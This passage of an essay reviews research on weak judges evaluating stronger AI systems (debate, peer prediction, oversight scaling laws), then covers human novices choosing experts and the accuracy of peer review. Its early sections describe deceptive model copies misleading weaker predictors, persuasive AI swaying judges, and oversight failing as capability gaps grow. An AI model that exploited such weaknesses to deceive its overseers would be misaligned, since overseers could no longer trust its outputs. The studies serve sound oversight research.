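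The original proposal requires training debaters on the judge's verdicts, which neither study did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train models to win, and found that this made judges more accurate, while training lone advisers to persuade the judge did not. Debate also helped human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where people judged disputed factual claims 10% more accurately overall with two opposing AI advisers than with one.

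### Critics for code and logic puzzles

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with newer models. Their debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, then argued about them in front of a weaker judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 combinations of models, tasks and formats, tied in four and did better in one. Judges usually did at least as well when they saw the solutions without any arguments.

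Debate hurt accuracy the most when both debaters were wrong. On programming tasks, a GPT-5-nano judge reached the right verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing two consultants who didn't respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. A judge that wrongly accepts both solutions gives neither system an advantage, so this failure may matter less for ranking two systems than for training on the verdicts, which would reward wrong answers.

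Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had more success with a different format. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then reads the solution and explains whether it agrees. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution but there is no critic.

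The table includes mathematics results from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most solutions are right.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's first statement | Full debate |
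|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
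| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The gains in the first three rows are large. The first is especially encouraging because the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, and the critic's first statement produced nearly all of the improvement.

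The other rows are less encouraging. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss in mathematics as a success because debate beat consultancy, but the judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and adding a critic only reversed that effect.

Elasky and colleagues find that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did some checking of its own in 67–82% of the cases it got right. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarized what it had read. The original study had only five pairings, so these conditions are still a hypothesis.

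Even the successful judges may not have checked much. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that they were largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, the critic helps the judge catch only the mistakes that the critic can catch. This is still useful, since these models were better at checking solutions than at producing them. But the critic was the same model as the proposer, so it was likely to miss some of its own mistakes.

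In self-improvement, the critic might be the candidate itself, and a developer would need some reason to trust it. Nothing in these experiments rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. One commenter on the follow-up post objected that a critic that is free to agree isn't debating, and that the setup is just a more elaborate way of grading. The objection seems right. The results show that an honest second opinion from a stronger model can help a weak judge, but the experiments don't test whether the judge can find the truth between two strong models competing to win.

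Developers can check the conditions in advance by comparing the critic's and judge's accuracy on similar tasks, but only where they know the right answers. Elasky and colleagues say they haven't established whether the benefits carry over to open-ended work.

### Larger leads and more persuasive models

In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues used four games to study how oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees: Mafia, debate, a contest involving hidden backdoors in code, and wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given Elo gap, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

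The study considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Dividing a large lead into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds chances to fail, so it helps only if the failure rate per step falls enough to make up for the extra steps. In an invented example, oversight succeeds 80% of the time across a 200-point Elo lead, so two steps covering 400 points both succeed 64% of the time. If oversight across 100 points succeeds 95% of the time, four steps all succeed 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 89% of the time, they all succeed 63% of the time, slightly less often than the two larger steps.

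Any judge who relies on arguments may also be vulnerable to persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to donate is different from convincing them that a flawed program is correct. In a debate the opponent is also an AI system, so the result is a stronger reason to distrust a candidate that explains its own work than to distrust debate. But a person judging two such systems may choose the more persuasive one, and debate works only if telling the truth gives a debater a large enough advantage.

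Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasiveness sometimes favors the truth. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker relationship, particularly when the judge had all the information. Arcadia Alignment, a group that researches debate, worries that on hard-to-verify questions, models' persuasiveness will improve faster than their accuracy.

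### Peer prediction

Peer prediction avoids asking the weak model to choose a winner. Economists developed it to reward honest reports when nobody can check the truth, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Their method scores an answer by how much it helps a weak model predict what other models answered:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question independently.
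2. The weak model, here called the predictor, estimates the probability that participant B gave the answer it did.
3. The predictor reads participant A's answer and estimates the probability of B's answer again.
4. A's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
5. The researchers repeat this for every pair of participants over many questions and average each participant's scores.

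Suppose the predictor initially gives B's answer a probability of 0.25 and raises it to 0.50 after reading A's answer. A earns log 0.50 − log 0.25 = log 2, or about 0.69. If A's answer misled the predictor and lowered the probability to 0.125, A would lose 0.69. If the probability stayed at 0.25, A would earn zero.

In practice, the answers are usually several hundred words long and include the participants' reasoning. The predictor first receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show how their answers tend to be related. It then calculates the probability of the exact text of B's answer.

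Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, and the others answer honestly, no participant can expect a higher score by misreporting its answer. This is because changing an answer by a fixed rule can't add information about what others will answer, and may remove some. If starting beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately, provided there are enough participants and predictors drawn from the same population.

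### Deceptive answers and capable answers

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on copies of the same model, some of which they had told to give false but convincing answers. The copies had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors had between 0.135 and 7 billion. The researchers measured how well each copy's score revealed whether it was honest. When the small models acted as ordinary judges and rated each answer from 1 to 10, their ratings were worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the copies were more than 100 times larger than the predictor.

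They explain this surprising pattern by comparing the predictor to a juror. An informant's testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out much of the case alone, but a weak juror has to rely on it. Honest testimony therefore helps a weak juror a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm, which makes the difference between an honest and a deceptive source easier to see.

These results are about honesty, but selecting a successor usually means comparing honest systems with different abilities, and the evidence on ability is weaker. When Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered questions in 85 subjects, a 7-billion-parameter predictor generally gave the larger ones higher scores. Across participants and topics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general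 knowledge. The method worked well in mathematics, where developers can often check answers anyway, but not in the humanities, where checking is harder.

It also depended heavily on the predictor. In a test with participants of up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. When models of those sizes were used as ordinary judges, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.24. All these correlations are low partly because an answer is simply right or wrong, whereas a score can take any value. The weaker model did better at peer prediction than as a judge, but using the stronger model as a judge worked better than either.

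### When most of the other models are wrong

Peer prediction's only evidence about the truth is how the answers relate to one another. If participants share errors, as current models often do, an answer containing the common mistake will predict the others well.

Suppose three models answer yes/no questions, with "yes" correct half the time. One model is always right, and two weaker ones are each right 70% of the time. The predictor uses each pair's true agreement rate. If the weaker models err independently, the strong model earns an average of 0.16 per question from its two peers, and each weaker model earns 0.10. If the weaker models always give the same answer, each earns 0.78, while the strong model still earns 0.16. The weaker models earn more than the strong one when more than half of each one's mistakes are on questions the other also gets wrong.

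So a candidate that is right where everyone else is wrong could lose to worse ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can help the predictor anticipate what less-informed participants will say, but not the reverse, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

This argument is plausible for a detailed solution that explains the tempting mistake, but many correct solutions never mention the mistake, and a bare "yes" or "no" can't. The claim that the help goes only one way also conflicts with the theory. By Bayes' theorem, if A's answer doubles the probability of B's, then B's answer doubles the probability of A's. A predictor with consistent probabilities would therefore give both participants the same credit. In the example with two weaker models that always agree, even an answer that revealed exactly what they would say could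 at best tie with them.

With only two participants, such a predictor would give them equal scores on every question, so it couldn't choose between a current system and its successor. The theorem guarantees that a participant can't expect to gain by lying when the others are honest, but it doesn't guarantee that a liar will score lower than an honest peer.

Real language models don't have consistent probabilities, but in Qiu and colleagues' experiments they could often tell an honest model from its deceptive counterpart. The honest model scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. The theory doesn't explain this success, so a developer can't rely on it continuing with new kinds of candidate.

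Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the method merely rewards similarity to the majority. Peer prediction still improved as the gap grew when participants came from different model families and equal numbers were honest and deceptive. This is good evidence that detecting deception doesn't always require an honest majority of similar models. But in another test, where a 7-billion-parameter predictor scored four copies of Llama, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller predictor, the results were better but mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Those copies had been instructed to lie, but models that share errors could have the same effect without intending to deceive.

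Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, study how to find the best forecaster in a group without ever learning what happened. They point out that comparing forecasters with the majority selects those who best predict the majority's opinion. Their method corrects for the group's error rate and can find forecasters who do nearly as well as the best one. In its basic form, it requires the consensus to be right more than half the time and its errors to be random. Shared errors break this assumption, because a forecaster who makes the same mistakes as the group appears to be right when the group is wrong.

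Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a predictor by testing several models on a small set of tasks with known answers. In their experiments, the 0.5-billion-parameter model would have passed such a test and the 7-billion-parameter model would have failed. Neither this test nor the calibration of judges on reference models is possible for open-ended tasks, which have no known answers.

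## How people without expertise pick out experts

People regularly choose doctors, lawyers and engineers whose work they can't check. Like a weak model with no answer key, they have to decide whom to trust some other way, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether they can do this well.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. His companion Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", or knowledge of knowledge itself rather than of any particular subject. Socrates grants, for the sake of argument, that such a science exists. But because medicine is the science of health and disease, a person with this knowledge would still have to test whether the doctor says true things about them and treats them correctly, and nobody can judge either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor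 can recognize a doctor, just as craftsmen can usually recognize others in their own trade.

Plato's argument resembles the view that a judge cannot recognize ability above its own. But it is about whether the judge knows the subject at all, so it doesn't settle whether a mediocre doctor can recognize an excellent one. Socrates also doesn't consider in this passage that patients can notice whether they get better.

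### Goldman's novice

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the modern version of the problem. Two experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which one to trust without first becoming an expert. Experts can assess each other by comparing each other's opinions with their own, but Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. In one respect this gives the novice an advantage over the small models that judged email labels, which mostly relied on their own answers.

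The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts, the experts' interests, and their track records.

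Novices can rarely identify the better expert by assessing the arguments directly. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. But if one expert answers every point in a debate and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and warns that it is delicate, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than a real expert. I think it is weaker than he suggests, because a novice who can't assess a rebuttal may also be unable to tell a real one from a confident change of subject.

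Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also prefer to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs, which could explain part of the difference. Knowing experts' interests doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding. An expert with nothing to gain may also be wrong.

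Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as a form of agreement. A university gives a degree to students who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that their examiners consider fundamental, so the degree is only as reliable as the examiners' expertise. Peer review has the same limitation. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

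### When agreement adds nothing

It seems obvious that two experts who agree are better evidence than one. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when this is false. Let *H* be a claim, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The novice should multiply the odds on *H* by

[P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, *H* true) / P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, *H* false)].

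The first fraction measures how strongly X's opinion counts as evidence, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing.

Suppose the novice starts at 50%, and X believes *H* with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. X's opinion alone raises the novice's confidence to 80%. Y's agreement then has these effects:

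| Second expert | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Novice's confidence in *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower of X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows X at random, 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Checks X's reasons and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Independent of X and equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 94% |

A thousand people who blindly follow X would leave the novice's confidence in *H* at 80%. Goldman compares them to a guru's disciples and to people who repeat a rumour. A second expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to reject *H* when X is wrong than when X is right, for example because they ran a separate experiment or tested X's reasons against objections that X hadn't considered. The same principle limits panels of language-model judges and peer prediction when the models share errors.

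Goldman accepts that a novice may be right to follow the experts if almost all of them agree and formed their views somewhat independently. When the experts are more evenly split, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are reliable and think for themselves. For example, he wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

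David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that a follower's agreement is always worthless. He thinks Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could provide evidence through their choice of whom to follow. A novice seldom knows how reliable a guru is, and if people tend to choose reliable gurus, a large following is a reason to trust a guru. But the followers must then be able to recognize expertise, which is the same problem the novice faces.

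### Anderson's criteria and two replies

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She argues that public policy can rely on science that citizens can't assess and still be democratically legitimate, because citizens can assess the scientists instead. They can look at a scientist's training and research, at signs of dishonesty such as undisclosed conflicts of interest, and at whether the scientist submits work to other researchers and answers their criticism. They can then check whether the scientists who pass these tests agree. Anderson applies the criteria to human-caused global warming and finds that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can use them easily.

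Anderson also notes that surveys show a gap between the scientific consensus on global warming and public opinion, which means many people either don't apply such criteria or don't accept the result. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* discusses how people's motives can distort their judgments of who is trustworthy, and uses a suspended Ebola vaccine trial in Ghana to show how hard it can be to assess experts. It proposes that experts should help the public assess them. This seems sensible where experts are honest, but someone pretending to be an expert would presumably offer help too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical, doubting that assessing the experts reliably leaves people with better-justified beliefs.

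Global warming is also a favourable case for Anderson's criteria, because the consensus is overwhelming and Goldman's objections to counting experts mostly concern closer disputes. The criteria can help a layperson find out what a field believes, but they can't identify someone who is ahead of the field, since that person's best ideas would initially fail the test of consensus.

### Students who graded tests better than their own

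Goldman and Anderson mostly advise novices not to judge the subject matter themselves. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested what happens when people with little skill do judge it. In one experiment, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test, in which they could leave the underlined part of a sentence unchanged or choose one of four rewordings. Students in the bottom quarter got 9.2 questions right on average and thought they had got 12.9. They were at the 10th percentile but placed their performance at the 61st.

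Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter. Each student graded five classmates' tests without an answer key, estimating how many questions each classmate had got right. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as those of the whole class. The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves.

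The average correlation between the grades and the real scores was 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers. The low scorers' grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the high scorers' by about 1.8. After grading, the high scorers realized their classmates had done worse than they had assumed, and raised their estimates of their own rank, which had been too low. The low scorers had just read several tests better than their own, but they didn't lower their estimates of their rank and, if anything, raised them slightly.

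The ceiling argument predicts the low scorers' failure to revise, but the correlation of 0.37 between their grades and the actual scores fits it less well. The class average was 13.3 questions, so most of the tests they graded were probably better than their own, and a judge subject to the full reversal would have given the best of these the lowest grades. If grades and scores roughly follow bell curves, a grader with a correlation of 0.37 puts two tests in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 73% for a correlation of 0.66. Seventeen graders with five tests each is a small sample, and some of the correlation may come from tests at or below the graders' level, but these graders still ranked others somewhat better than chance despite badly misjudging their own rank.

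In another experiment, a little training made people much better at judging their own work. Students took a ten-question logic test, and half of them then studied a short guide to solving such problems. The bottom quarter had averaged 0.3 right answers. Within that group, students who studied the guide correctly judged whether they had got a question right or wrong for 9.3 of the ten questions, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. But the training worked by teaching them to solve the problems, so they were no longer novices.

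Kruger and Dunning limit their argument to skills that consist mostly of knowledge. In grammar, the knowledge needed to write a correct sentence is the same knowledge needed to recognize one. A basketball coach may understand the game well without being able to dunk, and an art appraiser can evaluate calligraphy without having a steady hand. Both can recognize good work and lack only the physical ability to produce it. An AI system judging a better AI researcher is much more like a person judging grammar than like the coach.

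### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

The experiments are famous for a wider pattern, the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst overestimate themselves most. Much of this pattern could be statistical. Suppose nobody knows how well they did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile because most people think they are a little better than average. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23. A graph would look much like the published ones, even though everyone has the same lack of insight.

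Self-estimates usually correlate only weakly with test scores, which is enough to produce regression to the mean, where people with extreme scores on one measure tend to be less extreme on another. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) gives an explanation that accounts for the ends of the scale, where someone near the bottom has little room to guess too low. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) used methods designed to avoid the problem and found that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level, but Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, attributes that finding to how they recoded their data.

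Dunning replied in *The Psychologist* that the effect shrinks but remains when researchers sort people by a separate measure of ability, such as earlier grades, or correct for unreliable tests. His critics answered there that they still think artefacts produce the pattern, rather than a difference in insight between good and poor performers.

The criticism of the self-ratings, even if correct, matters less for choosing experts. In the grading experiment, Kruger and Dunning compared the marks students gave other people's tests with those tests' real scores. Low scorers graded less accurately, and regression to the mean doesn't explain why. On its own, it also doesn't explain why only the high scorers rated themselves more accurately afterwards.

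Dunning has since extended the argument from recognizing one's own incompetence to recognizing other people's superior knowledge. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of this work, describes the "flawed evaluator": most people who assess expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognize genius in other people and superior ideas. It suggests that organizations therefore have trouble identifying their most expert members and the best advice. The review is selective and focuses on errors, so it is good evidence that people miss superior knowledge but can't show how often they recognize it.

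### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, but counting how often an expert has been right seems to require knowing the right answers. He answers that a claim only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could work out whether this was true, but on the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something about it.

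This also answers Socrates. A patient can't tell whether a treatment is right by listening to the doctor, but can see who recovers. Goldman adds that lucky guesses are unlikely when there are many possible answers. A doctor chooses from thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find one workable series of steps among countless others. (Many patients recover without treatment, so novices still need to compare treated patients with untreated ones.)

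Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend. Credentials can then be better evidence of expertise than Goldman's earlier objections suggest, because the chain of appraisals starts from results that outsiders could check. It is harder to decide how far to extend that trust, since a student may not learn everything the teacher knew, and an expert may be worse at judging other people's expertise than at making predictions.

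A track record on yes/no questions has to be long to be useful. If one expert is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent, a novice needs to see about 120 answers from each for a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. Patients and jurors almost never have this much information, and Goldman admits that a juror can't look up the records of rival witnesses.

Forecasting tournaments collect this kind of record on purpose. The organizers ask people for the probability of events that will soon be settled, such as a government falling by a certain date. They then score each forecast by its squared error, which they can calculate without knowing anything about politics. A forecast of 80% has an error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always has an error of 0.25.

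In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock checked the usual signs of expertise against forecasts he had collected from 284 experts over about two decades. Doctorates and years of experience made little difference to accuracy, and the better-known experts tended to do worse, so a novice who picked experts by reputation would have chosen badly.

Past accuracy was a much better guide. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. Each year, Tetlock's team named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of them kept the title the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. The team also put superforecasters in groups together, which improved their accuracy and may explain part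 of the difference, but could hardly explain all of it.

Most of these questions had answers within about a year, so accuracy on them doesn't show that someone can forecast events decades away. A novice would have to wait decades to find out. Relying on track records also favours people who have made checkable claims for years over a newcomer who may be better.

### Buying expertise

John Wentworth considers the same problem from the buyer's side in the essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020). Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful people in the world, died of smallpox in 1774. That year, an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and sons from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. The king could have afforded Jesty's services, but he had no way to tell Jesty's remedy from the useless ones that other people would have offered him.

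Wentworth makes the same point about Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and a cure for cancer. Even if somebody knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure within five years, Bezos can't distinguish that person from thousands of others who claim to know, some of whom may sincerely believe they do. More money attracts more claimants of every kind, and imitating the signs of expertise is usually easier than acquiring it. Wentworth concludes that people sometimes have to understand a subject themselves, because they can't outsource the knowledge.

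However, a buyer can often pay for a test instead of trusting a claimant. In 1721, with royal approval, doctors in London tried an earlier and more dangerous form of smallpox inoculation on six condemned prisoners, who agreed in exchange for their freedom. All six survived, and one later nursed smallpox patients without catching the disease. The trial would be unethical today, but it shows that rulers who knew almost nothing about immunity could still learn something about who was right. Louis XV could have had Jesty's method tested too. This is Goldman's solution, except that the buyer pays to make the claim checkable sooner. I think it defeats Wentworth's argument wherever tests are affordable and reasonably quick.

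With many claimants, a test has to be very reliable. Suppose 1,000 people offer cancer cures, one of them works, and a trial passes 5% of useless treatments by chance. After one round, the buyer has the real cure and about 50 false ones. A second independent trial of the treatments that passed reduces the false ones to two or three. If each trial costs $10 million, both rounds cost about $10.5 billion, nearly all of it in the first. A buyer who can use judgment to discard the worst 90% of claimants beforehand saves more than $9 billion, provided the real cure is kept.

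The buyer could also offer a prize for a working cure and leave the claimants to pay for their own research. That works for a disease because patients and their families can recognize recovery. It fails when the buyer doesn't know which result to ask for. The buyer of the single-hose air conditioner, for example, might have offered a prize for the coldest air at the front of the machine.

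## How well institutions recognize breakthroughs

Journals, conferences and research funders ask several specialists to judge the same work and then combine their opinions. If this combined judgment is better than a single expert's, it should help these institutions recognize work that is ahead of its field.

### Papers that leading journals rejected

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted only 62, but most of the others later appeared elsewhere, so Siler and colleagues could compare their citation counts. On the whole, the editors and reviewers chose well. Manuscripts with better reviews later received more citations, even among those the journals rejected, and manuscripts that editors sent to reviewers received more than manuscripts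 they rejected without review. Yet the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

The journals' rejection of all 14 outstanding papers doesn't show that they were worse than chance at recognizing the best papers. They accepted fewer than 8% of the manuscripts that eventually reached print, and a lottery with that acceptance rate would reject all 14 about a third of the time. But if outstanding papers had had three times the average chance of acceptance, the journals would have rejected all 14 only about 3% of the time. Whatever skill the editors showed with ordinary papers seems to have helped them little with the best ones, although 14 papers is a small sample.

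Siler and colleagues suggest that review methods that raise average quality may also reject unconventional work. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a blog post, objects that they have no data for this. The objection is fair, since nobody measured how unconventional the 14 papers were, and a journal may reject an excellent paper because it doesn't suit the journal's readers.

Some other journals did better. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) surveyed authors in ecology and found that editors were less than half as likely to reject future highly cited papers as ordinary ones. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reports that in economics, reviewers' recommendations correlate with a paper's chance of being among the most cited 2% in its journal.

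Members of the US National Academy of Sciences could contribute papers to the journal *PNAS* without going through its standard review. The Scientist describes an analysis of more than 2,600 papers in which members' contributions received fewer citations on average than papers that had passed standard review. However, the top tenth of the contributed papers received more citations than the top tenth of the others. This could be because standard review removes weak papers and some exceptional ones, but academy members are also unusually eminent, so their best work might have done better under any system.

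All these studies use citations to measure quality. Citation counts don't depend on the original reviewers' opinions, but they do depend on other researchers, who may cite a paper because it describes a convenient method or because they think it is wrong. Publication in a famous journal also attracts readers, which makes the journal's choices look better than they were. Comparisons among rejected papers avoid this problem, and they still show that reviewers have some ability to judge papers.

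### Two committees reading the same papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews the papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

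*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, which is the source of the 77% agreement that Leike cited. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reproduces the 2021 figure by simulating pairs of committees with three reviewers each.

Breakthroughs should be among the very best papers, and there the committees agreed least. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

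| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except acceptances marked as doubtful | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Also rejections marked as close | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because any two noisy rankings overlap less at the extreme top. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that committees choose talks partly for broad appeal, which may be more subjective. But the full results suggest that one committee's enthusiasm for a paper did little to predict whether the other would accept it. The two committees selected papers for talks or special mention 54 times, and the other committee rejected 26 of those papers (48%). For ordinary acceptances, the rejection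 rate was 51%.

When the organizers asked the committees about their disagreements, roughly half of the responses described the paper as borderline. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed, so a second review improved the decision.

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked up the papers' citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

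Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. The difference is probably smaller than the two correlations suggest, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation. Reviewers did a little better when asked directly whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers correlated with citations at 0.16.

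After reviewers' scores were corrected for how strict each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. A conference can average out much of this variation by adding reviewers.

### Why two studies of grants disagree

Funders have a harder task than journals, because they judge research before anyone has done it. In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers had given each application a percentile score. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the most cited 1%, even after Li and Agha controlled for the field, the year and the applicant's past record. The panels apparently learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the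 applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

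Removing the poorly scored grants left less variation for the scores to explain, but the two studies also measured different things. Li and Agha measured how much average results differ between better and worse scores, while Fang and colleagues measured how well a score predicts a single grant's results. A real difference in averages can be nearly useless for predicting individual cases if those cases vary enough. The average grant in the full data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Even among the grants Fang and colleagues kept, a score ten points worse went with nearly 100 fewer citations. That adds up to a lot of lost research over thousands of grants, but it is small compared with the variation between individual grants.

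Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for the year of each award, and they suspect that rising citation rates and stricter funding created part of the correlation. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, so these trends can't explain their result.

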